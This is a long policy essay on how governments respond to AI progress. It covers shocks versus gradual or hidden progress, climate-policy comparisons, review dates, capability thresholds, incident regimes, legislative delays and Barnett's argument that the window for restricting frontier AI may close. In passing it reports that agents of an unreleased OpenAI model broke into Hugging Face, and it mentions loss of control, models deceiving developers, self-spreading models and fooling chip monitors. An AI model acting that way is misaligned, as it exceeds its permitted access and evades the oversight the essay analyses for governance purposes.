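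The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a fairer test of whether attention leads to binding rules than any Congress before it. It will start with detailed drafts, a caucus that plans to respond to incidents, and many voters who say they care about AI. Trump could still veto whatever it passes. But if another serious incident occurs and neither chamber votes on a frontier bill, it will be much harder to blame a lack of preparation.

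## What happens when AI progress is gradual or hidden?

Another serious incident would give the new Congress something to react to, but AI may also improve in steps too small to make the news, or inside companies where outsiders can't see it. Governments that respond mainly to visible jumps might then do very little, even if AI became just as powerful as it would have through those jumps.

### An illustration with invented numbers

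Suppose AI ability rises by 100 points, and officials respond only when they see a gain of more than 15 points in a year. They respond if the whole rise comes in one year, but not if it comes as 10 points a year for ten years, even though AI ends up equally capable.

Punctuated equilibrium predicts a different result, because each step that officials ignore widens the gap between AI and the rules for it. If officials act only when the gap exceeds 60 points, they do nothing for six years and then correct all 70 points at once in the seventh.

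The result changes again if officials compare the present with their last full review of the rules instead of with last year. The gain since that review is 10 points after one year and 20 after two, so with the original threshold of 15 points, they review the rules and respond every second year. The table optimistically assumes that each response closes the gap completely.

| How officials decide | Responses in ten years | Average gap at the end of each year |
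|---|---|---|
| Compare with last year and respond above 15 points | None | 55 points |
| Ignore the yearly steps until the gap exceeds 60 points | One, of 70 points, in year seven | 27 points |
| Compare with the last review and respond above 15 points | Five, of 20 points each | 5 points |

For reviews to help, officials should measure progress from the last time they changed the rules, not from the last review. If they held a review every year, measured only the gain since the previous one, and decided each time that 10 points was too little to worry about, they would never respond.

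### Creeping crises

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) calls a slowly growing danger of this kind a creeping crisis. It defines the term as a threat to something a society values or depends on that develops over time and across places, gives early signs, gets varying amounts of attention, and meets an inadequate response from the authorities. One example is AIDS, which killed Americans for years before the death of the film star Rock Hudson in 1985 led the Reagan administration to start treating it as a full-blown crisis. Another is organised crime in the Netherlands. Experts had warned about it for years, but politicians professed shock in 2019 when an assassin killed a lawyer who represented a witness against a gang leader.

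The paper draws on older theories, including Kingdon's, to suggest why attention lags behind such threats. The early signs look like separate, manageable incidents. Dealing with one can make matters worse, because attention falls once the symptom has gone, while the cause keeps growing. Officials may avoid the subject because taking it up would reveal their earlier neglect. A society may also recognise a threat but put up with it because many people depend on its cause. Boin and colleagues give big data and cheap antibiotics as examples, and AI tools that people rely on at work could easily become another.

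These explanations are plausible, but the paper proposes a concept and doesn't test it. It also defines a creeping crisis as one that gets an inadequate response, so a slow threat that governments handled well doesn't count, and we can't use the concept to estimate how often governments ignore slow threats. Governments do sometimes act on them. In March 1985 they agreed on a convention to protect the ozone layer, two months before scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. They agreed to binding cuts in the chemicals responsible in 1987, after the discovery.

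### Climate change and the summer of 1988

Climate change is a good comparison because its main cause grew fairly smoothly while attention to it did not. In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers warned that by burning fossil fuels, humanity was "unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment" that could melt the polar ice caps and raise sea levels. According to farmdoc daily (2022), a University of Illinois publication on agricultural policy, Congress took no substantial action in response. Over the next two decades or so, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from about 320 to about 350 parts per million, usually by one or two parts per million a year.

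In *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making*, Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues (2010) searched congressional records for hearings that mentioned "climate change", "global warming" or "greenhouse gas". They found only two between 1969 and 1984, then three in 1987, eight in 1988, 21 in 1989 and about eight a year from 1990 to 2006. The search must have missed at least one early hearing, because Al Gore, then a member of the House, helped lead hearings on carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect in 1981, 1982 and 1984. But a few missing hearings from the early 1980s can't explain a sevenfold rise between 1987 and 1989.

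Drought and extreme heat affected much of the United States in the summer of 1988. On 23 June, James Hansen, a NASA climatologist, testified to a Senate committee. According to the transcript, *June 23, 1988 Senate Hearing* (Hansen, 1988), he said that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence, and that the effect was already large enough to begin changing the likelihood of heat waves. His testimony made headlines around the country. He had testified to the same committee in November 1987, but the encyclopedia article *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)* describes the coverage of that testimony as relatively limited.

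The two hearings come close to a natural experiment, since the witness and the committee were the same but the weather differed. The comparison isn't perfect, because Hansen made a bolder claim in June. Senator Timothy Wirth, who organised that hearing, also said later that he had picked a date likely to be hot. In Kingdon's terms, he was a policy entrepreneur who anticipated a policy window and prepared for it.

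The heat was a poor guide to the size of the problem. In September, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that scientists disagreed about whether the greenhouse effect had caused the year's high temperatures, though most thought significant warming was inevitable. People reacted to weather they could feel, while carbon dioxide kept building up at roughly the usual rate.

Congress reacted with a surge of bills. Earlier greenhouse bills had mostly called for more study, but two of the new ones would have forced drastic changes on industry, and lawmakers expected parts of them to pass that year or the next. Instead, Congress set up a research programme in 1990. The Senate approved the United Nations climate treaty in October 1992. In April 2019, the economist Jeffrey Sachs told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, published as *Climate Change, Part I* (2019), that Congress had passed no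 major law to implement the treaty in almost 27 years. Congress passed a large climate law in August 2022, 34 years after Hansen's testimony. It relied mainly on subsidies, many of which Congress cut back in 2025.

Scientists had told Congress that the climate was changing. *Scientists' views and positions on global warming and climate change* (Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,350 testimonies from 253 congressional climate hearings between 1969 and 2007. In 86% of the scientists' testimonies that took a position on whether the climate was changing, the scientist said it was. Most of the scientists' testimonies that discussed policy favoured action.

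Vedlitz and colleagues had used the same search terms as that study and found 168 hearings up to 2006. If both teams used the same rules for including hearings, the difference between their counts means Congress held about 85 climate hearings in 2007 alone, four times as many as in 1989. Democrats had just taken control of both chambers, and Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had come out the year before, while no single hot summer explains the increase. Different rules could account for some of it, but a change of majority may raise attention as much as a shock does.

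Slow changes may draw some attention from officials on their own. *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005* (Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz, 2011) tested statistically what came before rises in attention. Physical indicators such as carbon dioxide levels, high-profile international events and new scientific findings all generally raised attention, though their effects differed between the news media and Congress. However, carbon dioxide rose so steadily that its influence is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew over the same decades, such as the number of climate scientists.

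The climate record only partly supports the late-correction prediction, because the correction that came was too small to match the decades of delay. Attention had been fairly high since 1988, so officials' unawareness of the problem doesn't explain most of that delay. As Downs would have expected, enthusiasm weakened once people understood what a solution would cost. Making AI progress visible might likewise lead to many hearings but few limits on what companies can build.

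Companies that sell AI have a strong reason to advertise its progress, while companies that emit carbon dioxide have no similar reason to publicize their emissions. This makes AI progress less likely than climate change to go unnoticed, except where companies use AI systems without selling them.

### Will any event convince people that advanced AI is close?

People can also see the same progress and disagree about what it means. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, predicted that the disagreement would continue almost until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He argued that no event before then would make everyone accept that AGI was near.

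The title refers to an experiment from 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Five of the eight groups didn't report it. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, because so many alarms are false. But when one rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving.

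Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but no event that everyone would treat as an alarm, partly because even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. The timing also depends on knowledge that the most advanced team has and outsiders lack. And when a machine masters a difficult task, people can always say that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky himself drew roughly that conclusion about chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

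He also doubted that confident experts had strong grounds for their confidence. At one conference, most members of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

ChatGPT did some of what an alarm does, which counts against a broad reading of this argument. After its release, people could worry about AI in public without feeling foolish. Local officials' support for regulation rose sharply, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

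ChatGPT did not settle how close AGI was, which was Yudkowsky's main point. He had said that some researchers would accept AGI as imminent only when AI seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation". Many users thought ChatGPT met that description, yet experts still disagreed about timing. An online explainer, *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, describes a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad as another possible alarm, which would work only if people had agreed beforehand what it would mean. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, and the disagreement continued.

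Nobody can fully test the prediction until AGI arrives. It also matters less for governments than for the researchers Yudkowsky was addressing, some of whom wanted to postpone safety work until AGI was clearly near. A legislature can require companies to report accidents without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

One reader replied that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, governments might not need an unmistakable sign. They could choose a milestone in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rehearse what to do when AI reaches it.

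### Does releasing AI in small steps help?

OpenAI has presented gradual change as an advantage. In a February 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and put regulation in place. He said OpenAI would release less powerful systems first, so that society could learn from mistakes instead of having only one chance to get everything right.

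The main objection is that officials may pay less attention when AI improves in small steps. An official who has used each new version of a chatbot may not notice how much the latest one differs from the first. Altman similarly wrote in June 2025 that wonders become routine. There are some signs of this in Congress, where the number of witnesses at AI hearings fell by more than a third in 2024 even though models improved considerably. Officials also reacted little to OpenAI's o1 until DeepSeek matched it. The 2024 election may have reduced the number of hearings too, though, so habituation may not have been the main reason for the drop in witnesses.

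OpenAI's argument and the objection can both be right. Regular releases can leave officials better informed about AI but less inclined to treat it as urgent. If a company instead held back ten steps of 10 points each and released them together, the public would see a jump of 100 points. Officials would probably respond, but they would have no experience of anything similar.

Small technical steps can also cause large shocks, as happened with ChatGPT, because a developer can control how large a step it releases but not how large that step seems to everyone else.

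### Progress inside the laboratories

Stepwise release doesn't help with systems that companies never release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that purely internal use will become more common, mainly because companies can use their best systems to do the work of AI researchers, whose labour is scarce and valuable. A company that gains a lead this way can use it to get further ahead, so it may prefer to keep those systems from its competitors, and some might never be released.

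When progress is hidden, the gains outsiders see differ from the real ones. Suppose again that AI improves by 10 points a year, but a company releases a new system only every five years. Outsiders see no gain for four years and then a gain of 50 points. Officials who respond to visible gains of more than 15 points would react to the release, but the company would already have been using much of that ability for years. They wouldn't react at all if the company never released anything.

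When a company hasn't released a model, outsiders learn about its new abilities only if the company tells them or an accident reveals them. Nothing forced Anthropic to say as much as it did about Mythos, and many people first learned what OpenAI's unreleased model could do when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Existing laws may cover more internal use than they seem to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could include use inside a company. A regulator could argue for this reading, but a court might reject it. California's SB 53 explicitly addresses internal use, and since January 2026 has required large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risk it poses. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so they might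 inform officials but can't alert the public.

### Can governments arrange to act without a shock?

Fixed review dates put a subject on the agenda whether or not it is in the news. The annual defence bill has done this for AI by giving legislators a regular chance to attach measures that were ready. Reviews can also show officials how much has changed over several years, which is what officials needed to see in the illustration with invented numbers.

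The American climate research law of 1990 shows how reviews can fail. It required a national assessment at least every four years, but the first came out in 2000 and the second in 2009, after a federal court ruled that the government had broken the law by missing a deadline. The assessment of November 2018 warned of serious economic damage, and President Trump said he didn't believe it. In April 2025 his administration dismissed the people working on the next one. Campaigners could use the deadlines to demand a report, but not to make a president act on it.

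Governments have much less experience reviewing AI rules. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, requires the Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029. In California, a state agency must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers. Legislators could create more pressure to revisit a rule by letting it expire unless they renewed it. But companies that disliked the rule would then only have to block the renewal.

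A company or government that sets a capability threshold decides in advance which safeguards must follow if a model can do some dangerous thing, whenever that happens. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such "if-then commitments" settle who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when. Anthropic used one in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. No such misuse had come to light at the time.

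Anthropic had written that threshold itself and also judged whether the model might have crossed it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Disagreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold can prevent any action. They add that without enforcement, competition tends to override voluntary restraint.

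Legal thresholds based on computing power leave less room for dispute. In the EU, a developer whose model reaches 10²⁵ operations in training must notify the Commission within two weeks, so officials learn of it even without press coverage. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. As companies learn to train models more efficiently, a model below the threshold may be more capable than those legislators had in mind when they set it.

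Crossing a threshold also achieves little if nobody is ready to act. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 powers and skills that governments would need in various AI crises. They judged that in the great majority of cases, a government could not use the capability in time without specific preparation. The exercise is better as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement, because it covered few of the capabilities and the researchers did the rating themselves. They also note that Britain's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away. A slowly growing danger might therefore appear in it only when little time was left.

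Mandatory incident reports are most useful for small events. One near-miss may mean little, but officials who receive all the reports can see whether near-misses are becoming more common. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system based on the American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model did not threaten national security. It would then have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering anything that weakened a claim in that argument. The agency could investigate and order improvements.

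This definition would include near-misses, because an event can weaken a safety claim without hurting anyone. But Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released systems, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. California's SB 53, which is already in force, may not have covered it either. Under that law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and the provision on models that deceive their developers is fairly narrow. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so it is too early to know how much companies are telling the state.

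Public testing institutes can track ability directly, without waiting for something to go wrong. By giving successive models similar tests, they can reveal a trend that no single release makes obvious. Britain's AI Security Institute published its first report on such trends in December 2025. However, the institutes still depend on companies for access and may never get to test a system that a company keeps to itself. CAISI's testing also had not produced a reaction comparable to the bank meeting that followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

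One reason may be that officials don't have to act when an institute publishes a worrying result. British climate law offers a stronger model. Under a 2008 act, an independent committee reports to Parliament every year on the country's progress in cutting emissions. Ministers can reject the committee's advice, but they must publish a response by a fixed date, even if a cool summer has made the problem seem less urgent.

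## Do extra years before advanced AI bring better policy?

A government that tests new models and reviews its AI rules on fixed dates can get something out of every year that passes, even a quiet one. Most governments do little of this. For them, there is a simple argument that a later arrival of advanced AI would hardly help:

1. Most AI policy activity follows capability shocks.
2. If advanced AI arrives later, most of the extra years will pass without a shock.
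3. Governments cannot become ready for advanced AI without policy activity.
4. A later arrival would therefore add little governance readiness.

People make a similar argument about technical safety research. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists it among reasons for not slowing down: if safety work done far ahead of time is useless, a delay may do no harm, but it brings little benefit.

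The conclusion follows from the premises only if quiet years do nothing to improve a government's response when a shock comes. On the combined view, they can improve it a great deal. The thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass the 1962 drug law within months, but the law's main provision came from years of earlier work. The argument is therefore most convincing for governments that do nothing between shocks.

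### Does activity depend on capability shocks?

This premise fits attention to AI best, since the number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings jumped in 2023 after staying flat for three years. It fits binding rules less well. Rivalry with China led to the chip controls, teenagers' deaths led to laws on companion chatbots, and electricity prices led to the federal law on data centres. None of these pressures would stop if AI stopped improving. A chatbot that never improves can still harm people, and it will probably gain users over time.

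A defender of the argument could reply that such rules do little to prepare a government for advanced AI. A law that makes chatbots remind children they are talking to a machine does not give anyone the power to inspect a laboratory. The premise looks much stronger if we narrow it to policy on frontier models, where it seems mostly right, at least for the years we can observe. President Biden's reporting requirements and the California and New York laws all came after ChatGPT and probably would not exist without it. The main exception is the EU's work on general-purpose AI in 2022, which was vague and incomplete when ChatGPT came out.

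### How many shocks fit into ten years?

The claim that extra years would mostly lack shocks is much weaker. Suppose shocks arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.5 a year. Three years would then bring 1.5 shocks on average, and ten years would bring 5. The chance of having no shocks is about 22% over three years and less than 1% over ten.

The rate is invented, but it is not far from the historical rate. Counting ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude Mythos Preview gives three shocks in the four years from November 2022, or 0.75 a year. Adding AlphaGo and starting in 2016 lowers the rate to about 0.4. If shocks arrive at random, about 47% of individual years would have none at the higher rate and about 67% at the lower one, so the premise may be true of a typical year. But it is a mistake to conclude from this that a longer period would contain few shocks in total.

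Shocks may depend on AI progress rather than elapsed time. Suppose advanced AI is 100 points of progress away and every 20 points produces a shock. There will then be five shocks whether that progress takes three years or ten, and the fifth will coincide with advanced AI itself. Slower progress would only spread the shocks out, from one about every seven months to one every two years.

The wider spacing matters if rules take a long time to write. The table assumes that each shock starts work on a new rule, that governments can work on several rules at once, and that a rule counts only if they finish it before advanced AI arrives. It uses two past delays in AI policy: 34 months from ChatGPT to California's SB 53, and about nine weeks from the Mythos announcement to the export controls of June 2026.

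| If shocks come every 20 points | Advanced AI in three years | Advanced AI in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks before or at arrival | 5 | 5 |
| Time between shocks | About 7 months | 24 months |
| Statutes finished in time, at 34 months each | 0 | 3 |
| Emergency controls finished in time, at nine weeks each | 4 | 4 |

In this example, the extra seven years do not affect emergency controls, but they determine whether a statute arrives in time. In the fast case, even a statute that legislators began after the first shock would arrive five months too late. Extra years can therefore be valuable even if all policy activity depends on shocks and slower progress produces no additional shocks.

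The result depends on why advanced AI arrives late. If progress stops for seven years and then covers the 100 points in three, the shocks will be as close together as in the fast case, and no statute prompted by a shock will be ready in time. The quiet years would then help only if someone used them to draft legislation. Slow progress might also come in steps too small for anyone to notice, which would mean fewer shocks. The argument against extra years is right about a long stall and may be right about very smooth progress, but it is wrong about slower progress that still produces visible jumps.

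### Can a government prepare without visible activity?

Some of the preparation for governing AI can happen with little public activity. NIST worked on its risk framework for two years before ChatGPT, and probably few voters noticed. Researchers outside government can also work out how to test models or monitor chips. But a government needs a budget to hire people and usually needs a law to give them new powers, so some of the activity has to be visible.

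Readiness can also shrink. Staff leave, presidents revoke orders, and knowledge of old models goes out of date. Suppose a government starts from nothing, adds *g* points of readiness a year and loses a share *d* of what it already has. After *t* years its readiness is:

*R(t) = (g/d) × (1 − (1 − d)^t)*

With *g* = 5 and a 10% annual loss, readiness is about 14 points after three years and 33 after ten, and it can never exceed 50. With a 30% annual loss, readiness is about 11 points after three years and only 16 after ten, because losses cancel most of the gains from the extra seven years.

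Nobody has measured either number for AI policy. The loss is probably lower for a statute or a trained inspectorate than for an executive order or a briefing on the latest chatbot. Extra years are worth more to a government that concentrates on lasting measures. If AI progress makes the old knowledge obsolete, slower progress also reduces the loss, which is another reason to distinguish a long stall from a long period of fast change.

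### How long does a binding rule take?

The delays so far range from weeks to years. The last column compares each one with the current pace of AI. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

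| Rule | Start and end of the count | Delay | Doublings in that time, at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024 | 39 months | Almost 10 |
| California's SB 53 | ChatGPT's release to the governor's signature | 34 months | 8.5 |
| China's rules on generative AI | ChatGPT's release to entry into force | 8.5 months | 2 |
| US export controls on Anthropic's models | Mythos announcement to the directive | About 9 weeks | 0.5 |

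The last column is a projection, because AI did not improve this fast throughout the periods in which legislators wrote these rules. If a legislature began work now and took 34 months, and the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, AI could complete tasks about 360 times as long by the time the legislature finished. METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Mythos could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, and 360 times 16 hours is nearly three years of full-time work.

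That calculation is an illustration and would make a poor forecast. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. At that slower rate, the same 34 months would bring a 29-fold increase, to just under three months of full-time work instead of three years. Any claim about being "too late" therefore depends heavily on the rate of progress.

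Some rules stay useful longer than others as AI advances. A duty to publish a safety plan and report accidents makes sense for a model of any ability. A list of dangerous uses, or a threshold based on computing power, needs more frequent revision. Legislators who expect to take three years to pass a law have good reason to prefer publishing and reporting duties.

The counts for the EU and California start from different points. If both start at ChatGPT's release and end when developers of general-purpose models first had to comply, the EU took 32 months and California 37. The similarity is striking because the two legislatures have little in common and the EU already had a draft on the subject, but with only two cases it may well be a coincidence.

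The EU's AI Act entered into force about two years behind the European Commission's timetable. The Commission's *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence* listed the second half of 2022 as when the law could enter into force, and the second half of 2024 as the earliest it could apply to companies. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024).

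Work on the law also continued after it entered into force. Companies can show that they comply with the duties on high-risk AI by following detailed technical standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023, with an initial deadline of April 2025, and that they had to be ready before the duties were due to apply in August 2026. The standards were late, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

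The nine weeks for the export controls are misleading in the other direction, because the controls relied on existing legal powers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the directive cited an export regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The controls took almost eight years, counting from the year Congress passed that law.

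It isn't clear that the old law let the Commerce Department regulate remote access. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked it. According to Mondaq, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

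Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points to another drawback of acting this way. Public rulemaking lets the people affected comment before an agency makes a rule, whereas case-by-case decisions become precedents that can add up to a framework nobody designed. Anthropic objected to the directive on similar grounds, while accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and a technical basis. Writing such a statute is slow, and a government could use extra years to do it.

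### Are late years worth more than early ones?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, thinks time is much more valuable when advanced AI is close than years beforehand. He wrote in 2023 that policy responses seemed to depend largely on what AI systems could do. He thought one extra day for policy work then was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. Officials can study a system once it exists, and a bill is easier to explain when it addresses a danger they have already seen.

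The hearings give this some support, since about 26 times as many witnesses testified in 2023 as in 2017. But readiness did not grow 26 times as fast, because the same senators can listen to many more witnesses without learning much more or passing any bills.

Christiano connected the value of late years to *overhang*, the gap between what AI has been made to do and what it could do with a little more effort. If few people invest in closing the gap, AI will look weaker than it is. Once interest grows, companies will quickly make the easy improvements they had neglected, and AI's abilities will jump when there is less opportunity to respond. Making AI visibly better today uses up some of those improvements, so later progress is slower than it would have been.

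He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would give back about half a day later on, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9. If a share *r* of the lost time comes back, the exchange breaks even when a late day is worth 1/*r* early days. To break even, a late day must be worth two early days at his guess of 0.5, about 1.1 at 0.9, and five at 0.2.

If the value of a day for policy doubled twice more after 2023, a late day would be worth four 2023 days. Losing one day in 2023 and getting back half a late day would then be a net gain of one 2023 day. Christiano was still ambivalent about deliberately speeding up AI, and he thought faster progress had probably become harmful overall around the time of GPT-3. He concluded that researchers should publish more about what existing models could do, because AI developers already knew this and outsiders did not.

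His critics mainly disputed that the time lost by speeding up AI is recovered later. They argued that nobody can use up an overhang without also discovering new abilities, and that visible progress attracts money. One guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the public would soon have discovered how good these models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. Another reply mentioned preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies that had found no sign of slower progress after a large advance. If that is right, *r* is close to zero, and almost none of the lost time is recovered.

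ChatGPT is a useful test of the argument. OpenAI released it three and a half months before GPT-4. If GPT-4 would have shocked governments anyway, ChatGPT gave them only those few months of extra warning. The extra months were probably useful, but they were few compared with the 34 months that SB 53 took.

The later years before advanced AI also have disadvantages, because AI companies have more money for lobbying, more voters use their products, and falling behind a rival country looks more dangerous. In May 2026, the White House knew a good deal about Mythos, but a few phone calls still halted a mild executive order.

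Above all, the late period has to last long enough. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI will be safe, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Officials also need enough time at each stage. A year with a very capable model is more useful to them than a year without one, but if the next generation arrives after four months, they get only four months with that model.

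The case for early years is that some work takes a long time however urgent it becomes. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They accept that most governments do not currently want to stop it, and propose building the capacity in advance and using it if the political will appears. This is close to the combined view, except that governments would prepare equipment and treaties instead of draft bills.

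Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the current course will probably end in catastrophe, which many experts dispute. Their point about preparation does not depend on that belief, because a government that puts the risk at 5% might still want to be able to stop.

Whether early or late years are more useful depends on what a government is trying to do. Money and attention can speed up hiring, testing and drafting a specific rule, so governments can leave much of that work until later. They do less to speed up designing a secure chip, negotiating a treaty or training experienced inspectors. Rules drafted very early can also focus on the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its uses just before general-purpose systems became the main issue.

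Early years are therefore probably best spent on establishing broad legal powers, hiring staff and developing methods of measurement, and later years on writing detailed requirements. The 2018 export law, for example, created a broad power that proved useful for a technology its drafters had not seen. But officials can also stretch such powers in ways that nobody debated, as the June directive shows.

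### Can governments wait too long?

All of this assumes that governments will still be able to act in the late years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that they may not be. He describes 15 developments that could make it much harder or impossible for major governments to restrict frontier AI, even if they decided that developing it further was unacceptably dangerous.

He starts with an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Governments would gather large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that made it possible to train dangerous models with less computing power. People could keep using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

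The plan focuses on training because that is the easiest stage to control. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model may take only a few. A dangerous model would also be very hard to delete completely. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers routinely make many copies during training. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival country that it had done so.

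Barnett rates how hard each development would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer; creating a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive and spread without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a world with more AI powers or a war between the main ones |
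| Reversible | Ways of fooling chip monitors; political influence of AI companies; refusal to allow international inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are his own judgements, but they suggest a serious problem for anyone who relies on a future shock. Three of the four reversible developments are political, and a shock could change those by making leaders accept inspections or stand up to companies. But it could not erase researchers' knowledge of a more efficient training method or take back a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

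He cites estimates that more efficient training cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 27 in three years and about 59,000 in ten. A threshold that covers every dangerous model today could miss almost all dangerous models by then. Governments could keep lowering it, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers.

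This does not mean that it is worse for advanced AI to arrive later. If it arrives late because training methods improve slowly, the threshold will also last longer. As with shocks, it matters whether a danger grows with time or with progress. Training efficiency is a form of progress, whereas chips can keep spreading and society can keep growing more dependent on AI even if the best models stop improving. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest as a case against wasting extra years, especially during a stall when AI is widely used but nobody is worried about it.

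It also applies mainly to strict forms of control. Barnett acknowledges that governments willing to accept much less certainty, for example by relying on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports, have less need for chip monitoring, so losing track of chips would matter less to them.

He thinks waiting for a clear signal would be a mistake. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it. He recommends measures that would not stop AI development now:

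- finding out where AI chips are, and requiring new ones to report their location;
- encouraging small customers to rent computing power in large data centres instead of buying chips;
- keeping chip production in few places, through export controls on the equipment;
- paying for research on monitors that could withstand attack by a hostile state;
- requiring developers to report their models' abilities and any incidents, and protecting whistleblowers;
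- sharing information between the United States and China to prepare for mutual inspection.

Barnett calls the present costs relatively small, though he does not estimate them. Chipmakers and their customers would probably disagree, particularly about chips that work only if their location can be confirmed. Most of the measures need legislation or money, so a government that acts only after shocks might not adopt them in time. But support for them doesn't always depend on fear of advanced AI. The congressional proposal to track exported chips got into the 2026 defence bill package largely because of rivalry with China.

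A rule that covers only new chips leaves out those already sold, so a later start exempts more of them. Suppose there are 10 million AI chips in the world and the number doubles every year. If governments start requiring trackers on new chips now, 10 million chips will lack them, and if they start in two years, 40 million will. The later rule might look just as successful, because either way a quarter of all chips would be untracked two years after the rule began. But under the later rule, someone who wanted to train a dangerous model in secret would have four times as many untracked chips to draw on.
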